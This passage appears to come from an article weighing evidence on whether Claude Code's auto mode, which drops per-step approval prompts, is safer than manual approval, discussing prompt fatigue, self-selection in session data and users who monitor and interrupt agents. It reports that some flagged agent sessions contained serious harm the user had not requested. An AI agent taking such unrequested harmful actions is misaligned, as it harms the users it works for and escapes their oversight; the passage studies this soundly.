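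There is some evidence for a causal link. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. But this is one customer's experience, reported in an announcement that promotes the product.

Self-selection also affects the comparison of real sessions, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Flagged sessions also aren't typical of all sessions. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. People who started just before and just after the change had different defaults that they hadn't chosen, so comparing how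 many in each group later switched off all checks would be more informative.

Users can turn off approval prompts and still keep control of an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. Some of them seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every action, which works only if they notice a harmful action in time to stop it.
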